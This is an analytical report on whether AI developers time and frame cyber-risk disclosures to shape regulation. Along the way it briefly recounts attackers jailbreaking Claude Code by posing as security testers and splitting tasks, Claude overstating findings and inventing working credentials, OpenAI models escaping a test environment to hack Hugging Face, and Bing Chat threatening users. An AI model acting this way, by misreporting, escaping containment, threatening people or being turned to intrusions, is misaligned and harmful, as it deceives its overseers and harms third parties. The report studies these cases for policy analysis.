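# Do AI developers time and frame their cyber-risk disclosures to influence regulation?

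## What AI developers disclose about hacking, and how the suspicion arose

Companies that build large AI models publish test results at launch showing how well the models can break into computers. They also describe the criminals and spies they have caught using the models for hacking, and in 2026 they have had to admit to intrusions by their own systems. This report calls public statements of these kinds cyber-capability disclosures. Legislators read them while deciding how to regulate the companies, so critics suspect that developers sometimes choose the timing and wording of a warning to obtain rules that favour them. Defenders answer that the warnings are sincere and often hurt the company that gives them.

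A dispute in November 2025 began with a report from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes a spying operation that Anthropic noticed in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting the model program on its own, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets, approved the move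 from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. The company also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to hold passwords that did not work.

Anthropic ended by calling for more sharing of threat information within the industry, better detection and stronger safety controls, but it did not ask for a law. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, called for regulation the same day. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that AI was "going to destroy us" if the country did not "make AI regulation a national priority tomorrow". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He said these people were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" in order to regulate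 open-source models out of existence. He was referring to models more precisely called open-weight, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and which Meta itself had released for years.

Security specialists had a different complaint from LeCun, who claimed to know the purpose of Anthropic's evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant who found the evidence too thin to use because Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise, meaning a trace such as a domain name or file signature that would help a network's owner recognise the attack.

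### Five kinds of disclosure

Anthropic's account was a threat report, a developer's description of how outsiders misused its models. Security firms have issued threat reports for decades, and AI developers now do so routinely. Anthropic had published one in August 2025 and published another in September 2026. It wrote in the November report that it was sharing the case to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published its own report a month before Anthropic's November one, in a much flatter tone. According to The Stack, OpenAI described attackers using its models to write basic malware of low to middling maturity.

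A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The cybersecurity passage in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 reads mostly as reassurance. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 could draft phishing emails and explain some known vulnerabilities, but did worse than existing tools at finding new ones.

In an incident report the developer's own system is the culprit. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a group of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. (Its author notes that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

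Developers also announce that a model has reached a risk threshold. Most large developers have a written framework that ties safeguards to levels of capability. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-hardened critical systems without human help. A developer may make such an announcement before it is sure that the model has reached the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a stricter tier of safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders also judge whether models have reached thresholds.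 Platformer reported that safety experts took the Hugging Face intrusion as a sign that OpenAI's models were already at the critical level.

The last kind of disclosure is the restricted release, in which a developer withholds a model or gives it only to chosen users, citing the danger it poses. This counts as a disclosure because the company has to explain its decision, and in doing so it describes what the model can do. The best-known early case is OpenAI's GPT-2, which is also where the history of the accusation begins.

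### What the law requires

These disclosures began as voluntary, and many still are. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in late September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

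| Kind of disclosure | California, SB 53 as signed | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Developers must publish a transparency report by the time of release; large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Developers must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office; no general duty to publish it |
| Threat report | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless the misuse amounts to a "serious incident" |
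| Incident report | Developers must report defined "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days | Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay |
| Threshold announcement | Large developers must publish a framework that sets out their thresholds | Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets the criterion for systemic risk |
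| Restricted release | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The incident-reporting duties are narrow. California requires developers to report certain events that cause death or bodily injury, catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage), and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An intrusion into another company that injures nobody would seem to qualify only under the deception clause, if at all. Even then, the report goes to officials in confidence, so a company that tells the public about such an intrusion has usually done more than these rules require.

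SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The wording is broad enough to cover exaggerating a risk as well as the more obvious case of downplaying one.

Neither law does much to determine when developers publish. They must release a system card by the time of a launch, but they choose the launch date. They can publish a threat report whenever they like, or not at all. The suspicion of strategic timing, meaning choosing a publication date to influence an outside decision such as a vote, therefore applies most to threat reports and public accounts of incidents.

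### Capture and ordinary lobbying

LeCun's phrase, "regulatory capture", comes from the study of regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in that article. In the classic version of capture, established firms welcome a costly requirement, such as a licence, because they can afford it and newcomers cannot.

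Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars, later gave regulatory capture a stricter definition, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. Regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues reduce the idea to two conditions for AI. The policy outcome must be against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have produced it. Both conditions are necessary, so a bad law that industry did not influence is not capture.

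Successful lobbying is not always capture. Suppose a developer discloses that its model can break into hospital computer systems, and then persuades Congress to make testing compulsory. If the tests prevent attacks and leave the public better off, the developer has lobbied successfully without capturing the regulation, even if it also made money. Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where the regulation does the public net harm, from weak capture, where it does some good but less than it could have. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. A testing law whose terms happen to suit the two largest laboratories might be weakly captured and still worth having.

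People who talk about regulatory capture in AI usually have in mind what Stigler described, incumbents asking for strict rules. Researchers have mostly worried about the reverse. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of them then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry would bring about weak regulation or none, but most did not think American AI policy was captured at that point. The sample is small and the interviews are more than two years old, but Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they class as mechanisms of capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. Because they counted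 what journalists reported, their figures don't measure how common capture is.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (shaping which problems policymakers attend to) as a channel of industry influence. This lends the suspicion some support, because a frightening disclosure would work through that channel.

Regulatory capture is also much easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars and commentators confuse plausibility with proof. They cite an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that enforced it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Generations of writers quoted the letter as evidence that the railways had captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it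 establishes only what one interested observer predicted. Nobody has published a comparable letter from an AI company, and a letter showing that a company hoped for capture would still not prove that capture had happened.

### The accusation from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It said it feared that people would misuse the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam; its concern was not hacking. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and of shutting out researchers who might have tested its claims. OpenAI defended the decision as an experiment in responsible publication and said that others would soon be able to build the same thing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

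The interpretation of GPT-2 as a bid for favourable regulation became prominent later. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times in July 2026 that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion belonged to a messaging campaign that began with GPT-2. In his view, the explicit message is that the technology is dangerous, and the implicit message is that it is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status". This is a reasonable interpretation of the pattern but weak evidence of a plan in 2019, because OpenAI released the full model for free nine months after the announcement.

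The charge that AI developers try to shape regulation in their own favour became more specific in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed that a new federal agency license AI models above some level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. OpenAI was an incumbent asking for the kind of regulation that Stigler's theory describes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry who testified beside Altman, warned the senators against rules so burdensome that only large companies could comply. Altman answered that licensing should apply to the most powerful systems and exempt small companies and open-source projects.

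In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic by name on X of "massive corporate lobbying" and of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, reports that LeCun also warned that a few companies would end up controlling systems that hold all human knowledge, and argued for keeping AI platforms open and freely available to prevent this. Hassabis rejected the charge in a CNBC interview a few days later and said that the discussion of regulation had to start before the dangerous systems arrived. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of this talk on all sides. Their examples of capture accusations that seem to serve the speaker's own interests include LeCun's and the record of the Senate hearing.

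Two years later, the charge came from the White House. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The dispute was largely about SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill in public, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it" (The Decoder, *Trump's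 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and would have preferred a single federal standard, but had backed a state law only because Congress had produced nothing. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that making simple rules early would prevent a restrictive reaction like the one against nuclear power. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, issued a long statement later that month. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports the part most relevant to the charge, which was that Anthropic had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the largest laboratories.

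That is a fair answer to the claim about startups, since a duty that exempts small firms can hardly keep them out of the market. But a rule might still burden some large rivals more than others. Sacks had meanwhile changed his argument, writing in another post that the "real issue" was Anthropic's agenda to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states.

Sacks was attacking an essay and a lobbying position, not a report of an actual intrusion. LeCun made the same charge about such a report a month later, in his reply to Murphy, and The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* presented the two accusations together. Even then, the political sides were not clear-cut. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who carried SB 53, responded to the espionage report by complaining that industry was pushing for a federal ban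 on state AI rules, adding "(not Anthropic)".

In April 2026, during an argument over Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of its Mythos model, Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing". His charge differed from the one LeCun had made against him in 2023. Marketing is aimed at customers and investors, and a company could frighten people into buying its product without wanting any law. Anthropic's usual answer to the broader suspicion, which a spokesperson repeated in September 2026, is that it has been calling for regulation for several years. By then Altman and Amodei were both asking for regulation and for independent tests before release, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that experts suspected both men of political and financial motives.

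An accusation of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tactic to defeat regulation. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* gives this tactic its name and recommends equal scepticism towards companies that argue for rules and those that argue against them.

### Accuracy and motive

In his reply to Murphy, LeCun claimed that the studies are "dubious" and that people spread them in order to regulate open models out of existence. The first claim is about accuracy and the second is about motive. Most versions of the accusation combine the two, but either could be true without the other.

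A disclosure can be both true and strategically timed. For example, a developer could withhold a finished, accurate account of a break-in until the week a committee votes on a testing bill. The legislators would learn something they ought to know, but the company would have chosen the date to influence them.

A disclosure can also be both sincere and exaggerated. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could read source code and identify complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and its fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience, The Stack reported. He may have wanted to influence policymakers in Washington, but an enthusiast who misread the model's output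 would have written much the same post.

LeCun's claim about Anthropic's purpose would need its own evidence even if security researchers refuted the espionage report. The company might still have chosen the publication date with legislators in mind if the report were entirely accurate.

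## State the accusation so that evidence can count against it

Nobody can test the accusation in LeCun's reply to Murphy, because it is compatible with almost anything Anthropic might have done after its espionage report. If the company had demanded limits on open-weight models, he could have claimed confirmation. It asked for no law at all, but a determined critic can attribute that to tact.

To make the charge testable, the critic has to state what the company would have done without the motive. For the November report, the claim might be that Anthropic chose that date and wording because it expected them to make restrictions on open-weight models more likely, and that it would otherwise have published at another time, with different wording, or not at all. Records showing that Anthropic's investigators had finished the day before publication, or that its lobbyists had been arguing against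 such restrictions, would count against the claim. A memo that matched the publication date to a committee's calendar would support it.

Sacks's charge, made a month earlier, needs more revision before evidence can count against it. A "sophisticated" strategy would presumably leave few traces, so a lack of evidence doesn't weaken the charge. Even if the rule he had in mind was SB 53, he would still have to name the rivals it would hurt and a statement Anthropic made to promote it.

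### Six explanations of a disclosure

The simplest explanation is sincere warning. The people who run the company believe the danger is real and want others to prepare for it.

Two other explanations concern regulation. The company may want rules that burden its rivals more than itself, which is roughly what LeCun and Sacks alleged. Or it may expect strict rules and try to forestall them by offering milder ones. In that case it publicises the danger together with its own safeguards to persuade legislators that it is already managing the problem.

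Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" refers to advertising. A model that can break into a bank's network can presumably also write good software, and customers and investors will infer this without being told.

The company may also want to distract people from other harms. Several researchers argue that talk of catastrophic risk crowds out more ordinary problems. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, object that safety research concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and neglects AI's effects on jobs and wages. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a similar complaint about deskilling and addiction, and links the neglect to technology companies' power over which risks get priority. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the vocabulary of safety makes exploitative systems look respectable.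 These arguments about where attention goes would hold even if every company were sincere, so they give a reason to consider distraction as a motive but very little evidence that any company has it.

Finally, the company may have had no real choice, because a statute set a deadline or a victim or journalist was about to publish the story.

| Explanation | Date | Content | Policy request | Cost to the company |
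|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | Soon after the company confirms the facts, whatever the political calendar | Details that defenders can use, including some that embarrass the company | None, or rules that bind the company too | Real, and the company accepts it |
| Rules that burden rivals | Before a decision on such a rule | Dangers that rivals' products share or have in a worse form | Duties that cost rivals more, such as licences or limits on open-weight models | Some, but less than rivals would bear |
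| Milder rules to forestall stricter ones | When a stricter proposal gains ground | The danger, with the company's own safeguards as the answer | Voluntary standards, delay, or a weaker law | Low, because the company already does what it proposes |
| Advertising | Near a product launch or a funding round | The model's power, often compared with competitors' | None, or a vague one | Low, or less than the sales it brings |
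| Distraction | When another harm is attracting attention | Spectacular dangers, and little about harms from ordinary use | Rules confined to the spectacular dangers | Less than rules on the neglected harms would impose |
| Legal duty or imminent exposure | Close to a deadline, or just before someone else publishes | The required minimum, or a reply to what others already know | None | Possibly high, but silence would have cost more |

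Several explanations for a disclosure can be true at once. A deadline may determine when the company publishes, a frightened researcher may write the findings, and the marketing department may choose the headline. A critic who alleges a regulatory motive therefore doesn't have to show that it was the only one, and proof that the company's staff were sincere doesn't refute the allegation. The dispute is about whether the regulatory motive changed what the company did.

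The predictions also overlap. Publishing a system card on launch day fits advertising, but SB 53 sets the same deadline, so the date fits legal duty equally well. An observation helps to distinguish between explanations only if it is more probable under one than under another. If a company requests a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors, that is more useful evidence than the card's date, because the request is hard to reconcile with trying to burden rivals.

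### Why a company might want a rule that costs it money

Stigler's 1971 article treats regulation as something that industries buy and politicians sell. Industries can offer votes and money, and in return they may get subsidies, limits on new competitors, restraints on substitute products, or controlled prices. In the classic account, which Engstrom (2013) describes as structural, a few firms each have a lot at stake and can organise easily, while the public's losses are spread so thinly that hardly anyone finds them worth fighting. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He concludes that legislators should mostly rely on existing general law.

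The theory gives good reason to expect lobbying, but it is little help in predicting which AI rules the lobbyists will favor, because the people with concentrated stakes disagree. Venture capitalists and companies that release open-weight models have as much to lose from a strict rule as a closed developer might gain. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". Moss and Carpenter say more generally that there is no longer compelling evidence for the old view that powerful incumbents inevitably buy their regulators and shut competitors out of their markets.

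Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) how a firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a large developer sells a unit of service for $10 and spends $8 to provide it. A testing rule adds $1 to its unit cost and $3 to that of its smaller competitors, which have to raise prices or leave the market. If the market price rises to $11.50, the large developer's margin goes from $2 to $2.50, and its total profit rises as long as it loses less than a fifth of its sales. So a company that supports a rule cannot clear itself just by pointing out that the rule applies to it too. A critic has to show that the rule would raise rivals' costs by more and that market prices would rise as a result.

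It is hard to state this accusation so that evidence can count against it, as an old dispute over cotton dust shows. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton-dust standard once they had complied with it. He presumed that the cost of compliance now protected them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms' silence could equally have come from inertia, from the difficulty of changing any American rule, or from broad public support for this one. They object in the same way to two economists who found that safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more and called the result "predation". Stigler had encouraged scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss think this inference, which AI's critics often make, is much too quick.

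Bruce Yandle's article "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) explains how people can support the same policy out of sincerity or self-interest. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the bans because legal shops were closed. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' argument in public, and the bootleggers had a reason to pay for the campaign.

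An AI company may employ both Baptists and bootleggers. A test result may alarm its researchers while its policy staff see which bill the result would help. One think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some people in industry genuinely support regulation, but that others with more selfish aims can co-opt their positions, even by accident. A former congressional staffer added that companies can promote people whose honest convictions suit them, without paying anyone to change their mind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. Yandle's account therefore implies that investigating a researcher's sincerity is a waste of effort. The bootlegger's influence is more likely to appear in the details of the bill, such as who is exempt and whose existing practice becomes the standard.

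### Offering milder rules

Companies can also use safety work to keep strict laws away. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between mechanisms of avoidance, which get a company out of an existing law, and mechanisms of change, which influence future laws. End-to-end encryption can be a mechanism of avoidance because it protects users but also spares a messaging company the expense of answering demands for messages it cannot read. Wu mostly used "mechanisms of change" to mean lobbying, but Yew and Judge add safety tests, open-source releases and techniques for training models to behave.

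Yew and Judge's argument about tests applies directly to cyber-capability disclosures. Large developers describe their tests as rigorous when defending the frameworks that tie safeguards to test results, but point out that the science of testing is still young when legislators propose binding rules. OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in a 2023 response to a request for comment. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that preceded SB 53, Amodei also pointed to the immaturity of the science and called it "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund research to mature the science, and this research lends authority to their voluntary frameworks while binding rules are delayed. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a larger fire has nothing left to consume.

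The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* gives a similar account of 2024. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let the federal AI Safety Institute test their models. Meanwhile, large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, which AI Now describes as a narrow bill that sought basic documentation and review from the largest companies. AI Now infers that the industry welcomed only oversight it could lead. But companies in the industry took different positions on the bill, so the inference has to be made separately for each company.

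Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety techniques fail or that the companies' stated reasons are false. They prefer the word "framing" to "pretext" because a pretext depends on a hidden motive, whereas anyone can observe which aspects of a technology a company emphasises. Their evidence consists of company statements and the incentives behind them, so it supports a claim about how safety work can help a company politically, but it doesn't establish why the company did the work. Amodei may also simply have been right that a detailed law built on immature tests would have been a bad one.

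Still, their account gives a critic something to check. If a developer treats its cyber evaluations as strong evidence when announcing its own safeguards, and a month later calls them too immature to support a legal duty, a critic can compare the two documents. The discrepancy might have an innocent explanation, since a company can revise its own policy faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The developer would look worse if it never offered such an explanation.

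### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Because most lobbying happens in private, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who watch it. Of the 17 interviews, two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with staff of American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy specialists in the EU and Britain. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways in which industry influences policy, invited them to add others, and asked which currently mattered most. Two co-authors then coded the transcripts independently.

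The experts chose agenda-setting most often (15 interviews), followed by advocacy, meaning private meetings, dinners and other direct contact (13); influence over academic research (10); information management (9); the status that technical experts and famous executives enjoy among officials (7); and influence over the media (7). The interviewer supplied most of the list, and the sample was not random. The counts show which channels these experts considered important but don't measure how often companies use them or how well they work.

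On information management, the channel that sounds most like strategic disclosure, the experts described companies that withheld facts about training data and labour practices, or that publicised flattering cases of responsible use. Both are close to the opposite of scaremongering. On agenda-setting, the experts talked mainly about arguments against regulation, such as the need to beat China. One AI ethics researcher did describe a form of distraction, in which attention to text and image generation lets police, military and surveillance uses escape notice.

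The interviewees disagreed about why a company would ever support regulation. One thought some firms really wanted to put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies back a rule when it would forbid something unpopular that a competitor is doing. The former congressional staffer thought a large company might want the law to copy its existing practices, so that it could avoid new spending while its competitors had to catch up. In that case the company would be seeking both milder rules for itself and a burden on its rivals, so it can be hard to tell these motives apart using only a policy request.

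Only three interviewees raised the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said in early 2024 that developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses and so were not trying to protect them, but that reason is weaker now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter because the billion-dollar cost of training a model already keeps newcomers out. This is a better argument, though it doesn't cover rivals who can afford the training or who give their models away.

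Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. A public request for rules is therefore incomplete evidence, whichever explanation it seems to support.

### When a biased sender can still inform

Even if a critic proves that a developer wants stricter rules than the danger justifies, it doesn't follow that legislators should ignore the developer's warnings. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), using a model of cheap talk, which means messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot verify.

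Let the danger of an AI model be a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The developer knows t, but legislators don't. Legislators want the strictness of regulation to equal t, while the developer wants it to equal t + b, where b is the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness it wants and the strictness legislators choose.

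Legislators cannot learn the danger from exact reports. If b is 0.1 and legislators believe whatever they hear, a developer that observes a danger of 0.5 will report 0.6. Legislators who understand this will subtract 0.1, so the developer will report 0.7, and the inflation will continue until the reports give no information about the danger.

A vaguer message can survive. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at x. Legislators who hear "low" choose the middle of the lower range, x/2, and those who hear "high" choose the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. The developer will be honest on both sides of the line only if it is indifferent between the two messages when the danger is exactly x. Its preferred strictness there, x + b, must lie halfway between the legislators' two responses:

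x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.5 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.3. A report of "low" leads to a strictness of 0.15, and "high" leads to 0.65. A developer that observes 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. One that observes 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "low" despite its bias. Exaggerating would lead to a strictness of 0.65, far more than it wants.

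A third message is not possible, because the same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 in this case, so three ranges would need a scale longer than 1.2. As the bias grows, the line moves down, and at b = 0.25 it reaches zero. From there on, the developer would say "high" whatever it had observed, and legislators would learn nothing.

Below that point, legislators learn a good deal. Their average squared error is about 0.083 with no message, and the two messages available at b = 0.1 reduce the error to about 0.031. A critic who wants legislators to disregard a company's warnings therefore has to show that the bias is large, not just that it exists.

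The dividing line is also off-center. When this developer says "high", the danger may be anywhere between 0.3 and 1, but when it says "low", the danger is below 0.3, so its reassurances are more precise than its alarms. The reverse is true of a developer that wants weaker rules than the danger justifies. With a bias of −0.1, the line is at 0.7, so when that developer says "high", the danger is at least 0.7.

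So it matters a lot whether a company tends to understate or overstate danger, and the historical precedents mostly count against LeCun's view. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries denied dangers and called for more research to delay regulation. If AI companies are like those industries, legislators should give their warnings extra weight. LeCun's accusation requires at least some of them to overstate danger.

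The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that legislators know b, which nobody has measured for any AI company. It treats strictness as a single quantity, but a company may want legislators to believe the danger is great and still prefer a lenient law. It also assumes that lying has no consequences, but false statements can damage a company's reputation and may now be illegal in California. If a disclosure has consequences that a sincere company can bear more easily than an insincere one, it is a costly signal rather than cheap talk.

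### When silence is evidence

Some claims in a cyber-capability disclosure can be checked. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed a sender who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender reveals. Both were thinking of sellers who know the quality of their goods.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants legislators to think its model is dangerous and can prove the true figure. If every such developer kept quiet, legislators would assume the average danger, 0.5, so any developer with a higher figure would do better to publish. Once those developers publish, legislators infer that a silent developer's figure is between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so developers above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only a developer with no danger to show stays silent. If developers want to look safe instead, the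 reasoning is reversed and legislators take silence as a sign of danger.

This explains why security specialists objected to the lack of indicators of compromise in Anthropic's espionage report. A company that wanted to alarm people and had technical proof would have had good reason to publish it. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work is cheap talk, because readers had no way to check it. One report can contain both claims that readers can check and claims they can't, and readers should not believe the second kind just because the first holds up.

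In practice, silence is weaker evidence than in theory. A company may withhold details to protect victims, to avoid teaching attackers, or because the police have asked it to. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the inference from silence also fails when outsiders are unsure whether the company has the information. Nor can outsiders draw conclusions from a silence they haven't noticed. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some of its users in February 2023, and that Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on it. They attribute this to public relations. The case is useful to compare with the alarming disclosures because a study of only what companies publish would miss it.

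### What it takes to prove capture

Evidence that a company timed a warning to influence a vote would show an attempt to influence policy, but proving capture requires more. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that generations of scholars have found correlations between industry's wishes and regulators' decisions without demonstrating capture. By his standard, the accuser must set out a model of the public interest that others could challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted with the intention of causing that shift.

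In AI, people disagree even about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up nearly as often. Someone who cares most about innovation will see a licensing law as a move away from the public interest, while someone who cares most about preventing intrusions may see it as a move toward it. Carpenter's standard doesn't settle that disagreement, but it does require accusers to say what they think the public interest is before they call a law captured.

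To show the shift in policy, the accuser needs to identify an actual rule and compare it with what legislators would otherwise have done. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, notes that Carpenter distinguishes capture of a statute from capture of the agency that applies it. A disclosure timed for a committee vote could contribute only to statutory capture. A threat report aimed at officials drafting detailed requirements would be a matter of agency capture, and the accuser would need to look at different records.

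Industry action is usually the easiest part to document, as Birhane and colleagues did by counting mechanisms of influence in news coverage. But visible activity may not have the expected effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI consultations to see whether companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. However, it examined a formal channel, and a threat report released to the press does not pass through that channel.

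Intent is the hardest part to prove, and accusers most often assume it. A company's gain from a rule doesn't establish intent, as the cotton-dust case illustrates. Internal documents would be the best evidence. Without them, an accuser can look for choices that the other explanations don't easily account for, such as delaying a disclosure until just before a vote without an investigative or security reason.

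By this standard, most accusations about cyber-capability disclosures are at best accusations of attempted capture, because the rules they concern are still under debate or have barely taken effect. Wei and colleagues warn that alleging capture at this stage can be premature and confusing. An attempt would still be worth exposing, and the accuser would need to prove only what the company did and why.

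## Check whether the disclosed capability or incident is real

Any of the six explanations could account for an accurate warning. If a warning is exaggerated, something else must also explain the exaggeration, such as haste, enthusiasm, a misread log or a wish to frighten legislators. Critics should therefore establish how much of a disclosure is true before arguing about why the company published it.

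How strongly an exaggeration suggests a regulatory motive depends on how often companies without that motive also exaggerate. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a regulatory motive shaped a disclosure. If companies with that motive exaggerate 40 per cent of the time and other companies 20 per cent of the time, a reader who finds an exaggeration should raise the estimate to 33 per cent, and one who finds none should lower it to 16. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. But the two kinds of company would have to behave very differently before a disclosure's accuracy could settle whether it had a regulatory motive.

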